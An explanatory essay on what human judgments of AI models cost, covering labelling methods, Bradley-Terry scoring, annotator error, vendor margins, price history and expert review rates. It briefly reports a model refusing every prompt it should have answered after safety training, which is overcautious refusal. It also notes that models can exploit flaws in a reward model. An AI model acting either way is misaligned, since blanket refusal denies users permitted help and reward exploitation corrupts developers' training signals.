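# What human judgments of AI models cost, and what goes unreviewed as a result

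## Paid human judgments and how to cost one

Companies that build AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, pay people to judge what the models produce. A program can check a model's answers on some tasks, such as arithmetic. But for much of what a model writes, a person has to decide whether an explanation is clear, whether a contract clause would hold up, or whether the model was right to refuse a request. The developer shows someone a piece of the model's behaviour, and the verdict that person records is one human judgment.

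Contractors do much of the paid work of judging AI models, usually through a vendor, a company that recruits them and bills the developer. A single verdict can cost less than ten cents or more than a hundred dollars, and models produce far more output than any developer could pay people to read. Price therefore helps determine which behaviour people examine. A developer can use an AI judge, a model that compares or grades outputs in place of a person, for many verdicts, but someone still has to check its accuracy.

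### What people judge, and what the verdicts are for

The simplest job is to read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. To build the public dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has some 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and to justify the rating in a sentence or two. People could not choose a tie, but they had a separate option for when both answers were invalid.

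Other people grade answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which amounts to a rubric with five criteria. The developer pays once to have a rubric written, then pays again each time someone applies it.

In expert review, someone qualified in a field, such as a physician or a lawyer, assesses model output in that field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of models on real work from 44 occupations. Professionals received a work request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, which they ranked. One comparison took over an hour on average.

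Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, so that the developer can find faults before they do harm. Red-teamers invent their own prompts rather than reading fixed items, many attempts lead nowhere, and someone must still judge whether each reply counts as a failure. Hours worked are therefore a more natural unit of cost than verdicts. In practice, red-teaming overlaps with evaluating outputs and writing preference data. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), an investor's study of one vendor, lists all three together as work for which AI labs need thousands of experts.

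Developers use the verdicts in three ways. In training, they use preference labels to teach a model what people prefer. In evaluation before release, they use verdicts to measure how good or how safe the finished model is. In monitoring, people check what the model does once the public is using it, for instance by reading a sample of conversations or of agent runs, which are full records of a model carrying out a task in many steps. Users also supply some verdicts at this stage. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes products that show a user two answers side by side or offer a thumbs-up button, and notes that some developers train on the results while others use them only to compare models. A user's click costs the developer almost nothing, but users click only when they feel like it, have no training or guidelines, and may not be able to tell when an answer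 is wrong.

Training, evaluation and monitoring differ in how much error is acceptable. Training can still work with a fair number of wrong labels, because the model learns from thousands at once. Errors matter more in an evaluation, since a decision to release a model may depend on a few hundred judgments. In monitoring, missing even one conversation may mean missing an important problem.

### From choices to scores

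Training requires far more scores than people could give, so developers use human judgments to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual method. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the reward model on their choices. The model under training then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes towards answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without that penalty, the model tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

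The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the hidden score of each answer. The person picks A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A is one point ahead, and 88% of the time if A is two points ahead. Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Some newer methods train directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but the best known, direct preference optimization, uses the same formula.

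The formula assumes that each answer to a given prompt has one score, that only the gap between two scores matters, and that everyone judging has the same scores in mind. Liu and colleagues point out that the last assumption fails in practice because annotators (people who label data) differ in expertise, attention and values. One fix scales the gap by a reliability number for each annotator, but that number is the same for every topic, and a good judge of poetry may be a poor judge of chemistry. Lambert, in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, adds that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions, which the formula reduces to one. Developers use the formula anyway because it turns choices that are cheap to collect into a number they can train on. Each label a buyer pays for records one choice, but not why the person made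 it or how close the call was.

### The costing, step by step

What a buyer needs to know is the cost of a usable judgment: a verdict that has passed quality checks, after the buyer has combined the answers of however many people looked at the item. It comes from this sum:

cost per usable judgment = (contractor rate ÷ contractor's share of the price) × (minutes ÷ 60) × people per item ÷ share of items kept + (fixed costs ÷ number of usable judgments)

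If a contractor gets $50 an hour from a vendor that pays out two thirds of its revenue, the buyer pays $50 ÷ 2/3, or $75 an hour. At six minutes per comparison, one judgment costs $7.50, and having three people judge each item costs $22.50. If quality checks reject a tenth of the items, the buyer pays for ten items for every nine it can use, so each usable item costs $25 before fixed costs. The hourly rate and the six minutes are illustrative. Errors in the inputs multiply, so each input deserves some suspicion.

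**Rate and vendor's share.** Job listings show the contractor rate, but the developer pays the buyer price, which includes the vendor's share. Mercor (2026), one of the larger vendors, describes itself as a marketplace that bills AI labs and pays independent contractors. Sacra's *Mercor*, a research firm's profile of the company, puts the contractors' share at 60–70% of gross revenue. The buyer price is the contractor rate divided by that share, so a $50 rate gives a price of $71 to $83. Adding a third to the rate gives about $67, which is too low because the vendor keeps about a third of the price, not of the rate.

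**Minutes per judgment** vary more than any other input to the cost. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, reports between ten seconds and five minutes per pair within a single project. Length and difficulty explain much of the spread. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) logged 21 people and found that a verdict took about 56 seconds of active time alone, and about six minutes when people also explained aloud how they had reached it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately hard questions with long answers based on a source document, and a plain choice between two answers took 419 seconds. The table combines these times with the example's other inputs, so its dollar figures are calculated and are not what the studies paid.

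| Judgment | Measured time | One verdict at $75 an hour | Usable judgment (three people, a tenth rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, harmlessness (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 56 seconds | $1.17 | $3.90 |
| The same, with reasons spoken aloud (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 365 seconds | $7.60 | $25 |
| Choice between two long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds | $8.73 | $29 |
| Comparison of professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | over an hour | over $75 | over $250 |

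The last row flatters the buyer, since experienced professionals often charge more than $50 an hour.

A buyer can pay less per comparison by having the same person make several comparisons after reading a passage once. In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. One comparison per passage therefore takes about four minutes, while three comparisons on the same passage take about 2.3 minutes each, including reading time. At $75 an hour, the price per comparison falls from $5 to about $2.90. However, a person who has misread the passage carries the misreading into all three comparisons.

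**Rejected work.** Buyers can lose more than the tenth of work assumed in the example. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three scores closest to one another. It then discarded the 10% of tasks where those three were more than two steps apart. Another 22% averaged out to a tie and were not used for training. About 70% of the items remained, a rate that would raise the example's $25 to $32. The original HelpSteer2 project also lost about 10% of its samples to disagreement, but Wang and colleagues report that the vendor and the research team together excluded roughly half of all individual annotations. A buyer charged for all of them would pay for six verdicts to keep three, or $45 per usable judgment.

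Whether a verdict is usable depends on what it is for. A tie is no use for training a reward model, because it doesn't indicate which answer to favour, but in an evaluation it shows that the new model did no better than the old one. The discarded tenth are the items people disagreed about, so a dataset that has passed its checks under-represents contested behaviour. The developer has paid for judgments of that behaviour and then discarded them.

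The fixed costs are guidelines, recruitment, screening, training and pilot rounds, which cost about the same whether the buyer wants 1,000 judgments or 100,000. The other costs grow with every judgment. If the fixed costs come to $30,000, they add $1 per judgment when spread over 30,000 usable judgments, but $30 when spread over 1,000, which is more than the judgment itself costs.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemises the full cost of labelling 5,000 TikTok comments through the platform Prolific. The team paid £18 for a test, £54 for a pilot, £162 for the main work and £77.92 in platform fees. The total was $416, or 8.3 cents a label, and the main work made up just over half of it. Published prices often leave out the other costs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of a human preference label at $0.67 from a cloud provider's advertised rate per word, and acknowledged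 that this excluded the cost of training annotators.

The fixed cost per annotator is higher for specialists. GDPval's judges needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators, requiring a relevant degree for science questions and software experience for code. Each retained comparison had three to five verdicts, so the average annotator contributed roughly 20 to 30 of those verdicts. If each annotator had needed one hour of paid training at $75, that would have added about $3 to the cost of a verdict.

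Fixed costs also keep whole categories of behaviour out of review. The annotators for HelpSteer2 were English speakers in the United States without coding expertise, so Wang and colleagues removed prompts that were in other languages or contained code. Judging responses to those prompts would not have been especially slow, but it would have required recruiting and training a second pool of annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference later paid for that, using a separate vendor for the other languages.

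Some of the fixed cost is the time of the buyer's own staff. Lambert describes a smaller contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The early weeks are spent on calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. At $25 per usable judgment, $500,000 would buy 20,000. A team whose training pipeline is not ready when the batches arrive may get no benefit from many of them.

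### What a second and third opinion buy

In the example, having three people judge each item instead of one tripled the price, adding $15. If each person is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, then the majority is right 84% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, also 42%. With five people, the majority is right 90% of the time and the price is $37.50. With seven, it is right 93% of the time and the price is $52.50. Each additional $15 improves accuracy less than the one before, and it doesn't improve accuracy if people are no better than a coin toss.

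The same $22.50 could instead buy one verdict on each of three items, which is the better purchase for many purposes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, at equal budgets, rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well the votes already collected from a panel predicted the rest. On one collection of emotion labels, the first vote cut the prediction error by 0.583 units and the second by 0.221, and in simulation, spreading the budget evenly beat concentrating it at all 15 budget levels tested.

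*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found the opposite for reproducible comparisons of two models, where as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than spreading the same total over more items. The best choice depends largely on what the buyer wants to know. A developer building a training set usually wants more items. But where people legitimately disagree, such as over whether a joke is offensive, an evaluation also has to measure the range of opinion, which one vote per item cannot show.

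The 84% figure depends on people making errors independently, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 15% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority of three is now right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and adding more people raises that only to about 80%. On the misleading items, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Three people will all be wrong on such an item 61% of the time, and a check that looks for disagreement will miss the error.

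A buyer usually knows how often annotators agree but rarely how often they are right, and estimating accuracy from agreement can overstate it. The professionals who graded GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. If these had been plain two-way choices with independent errors, each grader would have been right about 82% of the time. In the trap example, two people agree on 80% of items, so the same calculation puts each person's accuracy at 89%, when it is actually 75%.

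Annotators can share errors because they read the same guidelines, take the same training and are drawn to the same surface features, which Lambert lists as length, formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer. The vendor can also affect judgments. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the three groups of items that Scale AI's annotators judged show mostly firm preferences, while the multilingual items, which came through another vendor, cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to state firm preferences, though they allow that easier prompts may explain the difference. Each annotator judges many items, so individual habits matter too. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one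 dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

Correcting an error that reviewers share takes a different kind of reviewer, or the same reviewers with more time and better means of checking. Both raise the cost of a judgment, and a buyer who measures quality by agreement will see little reason to pay. A buyer can also raise agreement by paying for judgments and discarding those that disagree. HelpSteer2-Preference raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by keeping the three closest scores and dropping the most contested tasks. This filtering probably removed some careless work, but it would have raised the figure even if it hadn't.

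### Why buyers pay for the same labels again

A preference label records which answer was better under the guidelines at the time. A developer might tell annotators to prefer a flat refusal whenever a question touches on illegal drugs, then later decide that the model should give safety advice to people who already use them. In some of the stored pairs, the rejected answer would now be the better one. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the developer can't tell which pairs are affected without paying people to read them again. Rereading 10,000 pairs at $25 each would cost $250,000, on top of the cost of writing new guidelines and retraining the annotators.

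*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a related problem. After the first training run on human safety comparisons, the model refused every prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but the balance within that 1% was wrong, and the team had to correct the data and train again. To maintain label quality, the team also audited a sample of labels each week to find gaps in the instructions, then gave all the labelers new ones.

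Labels go out of date even when the policy doesn't change. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write and fail in different ways. A new generation of models therefore needs new comparisons. Evaluation judgments go out of date even faster, because they describe one version of one model. For GDPval, OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so evaluating another model the same way takes 1,980 new comparisons of over an hour each.

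A developer can prepare for policy changes by storing the reasons for each choice along with the choice itself. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) proposes storing the attributes behind each safety label and deriving the label from them by fixed rules. If the rules changed, a computer could in principle recompute the labels. However, a language model assigns the attributes, so its mistakes would carry over into every new version of the labels. If a new policy depended on something nobody had recorded, people would still have to review the original answers again.

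The cost of recording reasons for a verdict depends on how long the verdict takes without them. In PERSONAJUDGE, spoken reasons added about five minutes to a 56-second verdict. At $75 an hour, that is $6.43, enough to buy five more verdicts without reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues asked for less, mostly highlighted passages and ticked boxes, from people who had already spent seven minutes reading. Their full procedure added 36 seconds, or 75 cents, to a verdict costing $8.73. On long and difficult material, a buyer has little excuse for not recording reasons. On short exchanges, it is cheaper to buy the verdict alone and pay for it again when the policy changes.

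## What preference labels have cost since 2017

A 2017 estimate put the cost of a preference label at under a cent. By 2026, a common rule of thumb was a dollar or more. Pay has changed much less than the work each label requires. In 2017, people judged clips lasting a second or two, while people on later projects had to read long answers and check their sources.

### From video clips to long answers

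In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between two video clips. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents a label. This notional price excludes any vendor's share and is not a record of what the contractors earned. The computing for the same experiment cost about $25, so the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

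Text takes longer to judge. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had people compare two short summaries of a Reddit post. They first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, then compared the two on a nine-point scale. OpenAI recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies and paid them by the hour. The paper gives no wage, but it says the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 4,000 hours, each of the roughly 64,000 comparisons took about two to four minutes.

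A year later, a comparison for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, labelers read both answers and their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then chose between the answers. Most of the intermediate steps were optional in nine out of ten comparisons, and training used only the final choice. At ten minutes each, the 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours of work, mostly by people with degrees.

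The papers on some of the best-known projects don't give the cost per label. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors and a much broader range of tasks than summarising. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), with longer conversations than the public datasets of the time. If each comparison had cost a dollar, Meta would have spent over $1 million.

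A paper's label count can also understate the work a buyer paid for. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), five people answered each query in 5% of cases, which alone raised the number of answers by a fifth. The vendor also mixed in test items with known answers to check the freelancers. The paper acknowledges that the human cost was somewhat higher than its label counts suggest.

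Some later labels require writing as well as choosing. In part of the data described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each record ranks an edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. The price of such a record therefore includes paying someone to write the edit.

### Prices since 2023

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates a cost of $0.67 for comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, the same task that OpenAI's contractors did in 2020. Google's cloud service advertised labelling at $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about 11 cents a unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67. If a comparison took two minutes, that would be about $20 an hour. A price per word doesn't account for difficulty, so when a comparison takes longer than expected, the vendor or the worker bears the cost that a buyer paying by the hour would bear.

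Even at a low price per pair, labeling one prompt can be expensive. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a cost of ¥6.3 (about $0.88) for three people to judge one pair, or 29 cents a verdict. Comparing nine answers to one prompt with each other takes 36 pairs. The paper puts the cost of such a prompt at about ¥150, although 36 pairs at ¥6.3 come to ¥227. Both figures exceed $20. Lambert's textbook, which puts a human preference label in 2026 at around $1 or more, also mentions costs above $10 per prompt. A buyer comparing quotes should check whether they are per verdict, per pair or per prompt.

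*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and gives a range of ten seconds to five minutes for labelling one. These ranges do not fit a single hourly rate, since $0.10 for ten seconds is $36 an hour and $0.70 for five minutes is $8.40 an hour. The estimates may be averages over batches. They also understate what another buyer would pay, because some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without compensation.

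Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the estimated prices, these labels cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

Some of the saving came from letting annotators use search engines and AI models, and from having models check many factual pairs in advance. But the team also chose easier pairs, giving priority to those with an objective answer and little controversy and discarding those where an annotator could not tell which answer was better. For pairs that only a specialist could judge, it considered models with tools the only practical alternative to paying experts. A low average price can therefore mean that people did not review the difficult behaviour.

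The paper's budgeting advice is based on prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples, and $0.01 per pair for automatic filtering. Its example divides $50,000 among 50,000 human labels, 500,000 AI labels and several million filtered pairs, but the labels alone would use the whole budget. Cutting the AI labels to 250,000 would leave $12,500, enough to filter 1.25 million pairs.

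The table lists these prices. "Paid" means the buyer reports spending the money, "estimated" means the source gives an approximate cost, and "derived" means the figure is calculated from the source's numbers.

| Year | Task | Time per verdict | Who judged | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Choose between two short clips (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 seconds | Contractors | $0.007 per label | Derived from an estimate at minimum wage |
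| 2020 | Choose between two summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | About 2 minutes or more (derived) | Freelancers and vendors' staff | None given | – |
| 2021 | Choose between two answers with references (*WebGPT*) | 10 minutes | Contractors, mostly graduates | None given | – |
| 2021–22 | Classify a harmful passage (*TIME*; not a preference label) | 2–4 minutes (derived) | Outsourcing staff in Kenya | $0.45–$0.75 per passage | Derived from the contract rate |
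| 2022 | Compare answers to varied requests (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) | None given | About 40 contractors | None given | – |
| 2023 | Compare two chatbot answers (*Llama 2*) | None given | Human annotators | None given | – |
| 2023 | Choose between two summaries (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | None given | A cloud labelling service, hypothetically | $0.67 per label | Estimated from an advertised rate |
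| 2024 | Compare two answers (*HRLAIF*) | None given | Three annotators per pair | ¥6.3 per pair (about $0.88) | Stated, without saying how calculated |
| 2025 | Compare two answers, with tools (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 10 seconds–5 minutes | Trained annotators and unpaid authors | $0.10–$0.70 per pair | Estimated |
| 2026 | Classify a short comment (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*; not a preference label) | About 11 seconds (derived) | Six crowdworkers | $0.083 per comment, $0.051 per verdict | Paid; price per verdict derived |
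| 2026 | Preference label in general (Lambert) | None given | Unspecified | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt | Estimated |

### One human label against one AI label

The TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, allows a comparison of human and AI prices on the same material. The crowdworkers and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, both judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about 0.11 cents each. A human label cost 8.3 cents, 77 times as much.

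The paper describes AI labelling as costing roughly a tenth as much as human labelling, but that figure compares the total costs of two training sets of different sizes. The 3,800 human labels cost $316, while an AI-labelled set almost seven times as large cost $28. Per label, human labelling cost more than 70 times as much.

The figure of 8.3 cents per comment also doesn't account for how many people judged each one. Six people judged each of 250 comments, three judged each of another 950, and one judged each of the remaining 3,800. That makes 8,150 judgments at an average of 5.1 cents each, or 47 times the price of an AI label. Every comment in the human training set was judged by only one person, so that set cost closer to $194 than to $316. On that basis, the AI training set costs about a seventh as much as the human one.

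Replacing the human training labels would have cut the whole bill by much less. The remaining $222 paid for labels on the other 1,200 comments, which several people judged. These comments were the test set used to measure how well each approach worked. Using GPT-5.2 to label the training set and people to label the test set would therefore cost about $250, compared with $416 for using people throughout. That saves 40%, even though each AI label is dozens of times cheaper. The percentage saved grows with the size of the training set, because the test set can stay the same size. These figures don't show whether the AI labels train as good a model.

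The gap between human and AI prices was narrower in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which put a human label at $0.67 and an AI label at $0.06, about an eleventh as much. The AI price covered two passes by GPT-4, with the order of the summaries reversed in the second to offset any preference for the summary shown first. The two studies do not show a clear trend, because a Reddit post with two summaries is much longer than a TikTok comment. Lambert does describe a trend, in which the cost of human labour stays roughly constant while AI feedback of a given quality gets cheaper.

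### What the people judging earn

The price of a label is a poor guide to what the labeler earns. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a system to detect such material. The contracts set the rate OpenAI would pay Sama at $12.50 an hour, while Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

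Workers told *TIME* that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. If OpenAI paid for all nine hours, each passage cost it 45 to 75 cents, of which the worker received roughly 5 to 12 cents. Sama disputed the workload and said it was 70 passages a shift, which would raise OpenAI's cost to about $1.61 per passage. It also gave a higher range for pay and said the hourly rate covered managers, quality checks and other overheads. Prices per label do not account for the lasting distress that the workers interviewed described from what they had read.

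The TikTok study also involved hostile material, though its comments were far shorter. The researchers paid crowdworkers in Germany £9 an hour, or about $12, and the platform's fee brought the buyer's price to about $16, fairly close to the $12.50 an hour that Sama charged. The crowdworkers received about three quarters of the buyer's price, while the Kenyan workers received between 11% and 16%. Living costs differ between the countries, and Sama provided offices and supervision that a crowdwork platform does not. Still, a buyer who wants to know whether annotators earn a reasonable wage has to ask what they are paid, because the invoice doesn't include it.

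Other projects drew on several labour markets. Of the 21 people who answered a survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The average wage for such a group could fall because the vendor recruited more people in a country with lower wages, even if nobody took a pay cut. The hourly figures from 2017, Kenya and the TikTok study come from different countries and kinds of work, and the 2017 figure is only an assumption, so they don't establish whether pay for generalists, people without specialist qualifications, has risen or fallen.

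### Have labels become dearer?

Holding pay constant isolates the effect of harder tasks. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which Christiano and colleagues assumed, a comparison of two clips would cost 0.7 cents, a comparison of two summaries at least 23 cents, and a WebGPT comparison $1.21. The cost per comparison would have risen nearly 170-fold in four years.

The TikTok verdicts are closer in length to the 2017 task, and they cost about seven times as much. Three factors multiply to give that increase:

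- Time per verdict rose from 3.6 seconds to about 11, a factor of 3.2.
- Hourly pay rose from an assumed $7.25 to $12, a factor of 1.7.
- The platform's fee added a third.

Even for two quick tasks, extra time explains more of the increase than higher pay does. Inflation would account for some of the rise in pay, and the platform's fee counts toward the increase only because the 2017 estimate left out any such charge. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that buyers now ask for more work, but weak evidence that the same work has become more expensive.

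A task can also become harder without any change in its instructions, because as models improve, obvious mistakes become rarer and more comparisons are close. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a person's summary with a model's, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model.

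If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, each person would be right about 89% of the time on the easier pairs and 77% on the harder ones. A majority vote of three people on the harder pairs would be right 87% of the time, still slightly less often than one person on the easier pairs. A reliable label could therefore cost more than three times as much even if the price of each verdict stayed the same. Extra votes may help less in practice. On pairs that several contractors had judged, combining three verdicts raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%.

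A developer's labelling bill can also rise steeply while the price of a label stays the same, because each additional label improves the model less. In the same summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. At two minutes per comparison, going from 8,000 to 16,000 takes about 270 hours, while going from 32,000 to 64,000 takes nearly 1,100 hours for a similar gain. For *WebGPT*, the gain per doubling was about 1.8%, but each comparison took five times as long.

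A fair price index would track what buyers pay each year, adjusted for inflation, to have people judge the same items to a fixed accuracy, including the cost of extra votes and rejected work. The instructions, the tools, and the judges' qualifications and countries would stay the same. Publishing the contractor rate alongside the index would show whether a fall in price came from faster work, the vendor taking a smaller share, or lower pay.

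A developer could keep such an index for its own purchases. It would set aside 500 varied items whose answers a trusted panel had settled, and each year pay people who had not seen the items to judge them. At the earlier example's $25 per usable judgment, this would cost $12,500 a year. The developer would also need to record the minutes spent, because a vendor's price per label does not show whether people are reading more carefully or their time has become more expensive.

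## What expert review costs

A developer pays roughly $65 to $820 to have a specialist compare two pieces of professional work. The time involved is the same at both ends of that range, but the hourly rate differs because vendors advertise very different pay for what looks like the same work.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the pay rates the vendors offer. The site checks their public job boards every hour and recalculates each vendor's median rate daily, using a 28-day window. On 4 December 2026, the last day of the edition used here, 3,988 open roles had a stated hourly rate.

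Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24. Across all countries, the low end was $12, at Welo Data, partly because the vendors hire in different places. Counting only roles open to US residents removes some of that effect but probably not all, since those roles may also be open to people in countries with lower wages. The pay gap in these professions is also unusually wide. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one.

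The site also gives medians by field, without limiting them to roles open to US residents:

| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

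No vendor's median for medicine, law or finance alone comes near $300. A combined group's median can't be higher than the highest median among its parts, so Surge AI's $300 must depend on roles that these rows leave out, which makes it a poor guide to what a physician or a lawyer costs. A more useful middle value is $90, the median across all vendors for maths and science roles open to US residents. That is still well above the national average for AI trainers, which Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, puts at $31 an hour in early 2026.

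A job board doesn't show whether anyone accepted an advertised rate. A role that stays open for a month because no qualified person will take it can count as much towards the median as one that hires hundreds of people. The median excludes roles that don't state an hourly rate. Listings also don't show how many hours of work a contractor will get, or how much unpaid time goes into applications and tests. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes contractors on $150 an hour or more whose position is precarious because vendors treat even the most qualified as expendable.

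### The vendors' share, and what developers spend

Mercor's finances are the best evidence of how much vendors add to what contractors are paid. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% ($559 million) came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

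Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the contractors' share. That share is about two thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report. The summary also gives Mercor's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after direct costs, as 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% next year and 56% by 2030.

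If contractor pay were Mercor's only direct cost, buyers would have paid $123 an hour in 2025 and $134 in mid-2026 for a contractor earning $90. At the forecast margins, they would pay $167 next year and $205 in 2030 for a contractor earning the same $90. Mercor expects some of the margin increase to come from a changing mix of business, so the price of an expert hour may not rise that far. But buyers planning several years ahead can't assume that the vendor's share will stay at a third.

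Two thirds of $614 million is about $410 million for contractors in six months. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Split equally, the money would give each expert about $82, less than an hour's pay at $90 an hour. Most of the network must do little or no paid work in a given half-year, so its size is a poor guide to how much expert review is available.

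Mercor's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Sacra estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October. Not all of this revenue pays for judgments, because Mercor also sells simulated software environments in which AI agents practise tasks, and its contractors write training material as well as assess output.

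OpenAI once forecast internally that its spending on training data would fall from $500 million that year to about $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Since then, foundation-model makers have paid one vendor more than $500 million in six months. The recruiting company Pin, citing a 2025 investigation by *TIME*, puts spending on human-generated training data at roughly $1 billion a year for each major lab. The industry has clearly not cut back, but OpenAI might have, since neither figure shows its purchases separately. Its forecast may also have covered data that no contractor produced, such as licensed text.

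Even $1 billion is small beside a leading developer's other costs. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If OpenAI spent as much on human data as a typical major lab, that was about 5% of its research and development spending.

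### From an hourly rate to the price of a verdict

For GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues timed the reviewers with task-monitoring software. A review took 109 minutes on average. They estimated its cost at $86 by multiplying the time by the median US wage for each occupation, which works out at about $47 an hour. They warn that this probably understates the market price, because they recruited unusually experienced people. The estimate also leaves out any vendor's share. If the contractor received $86 and the vendor kept a third of the price, the buyer would pay $129.

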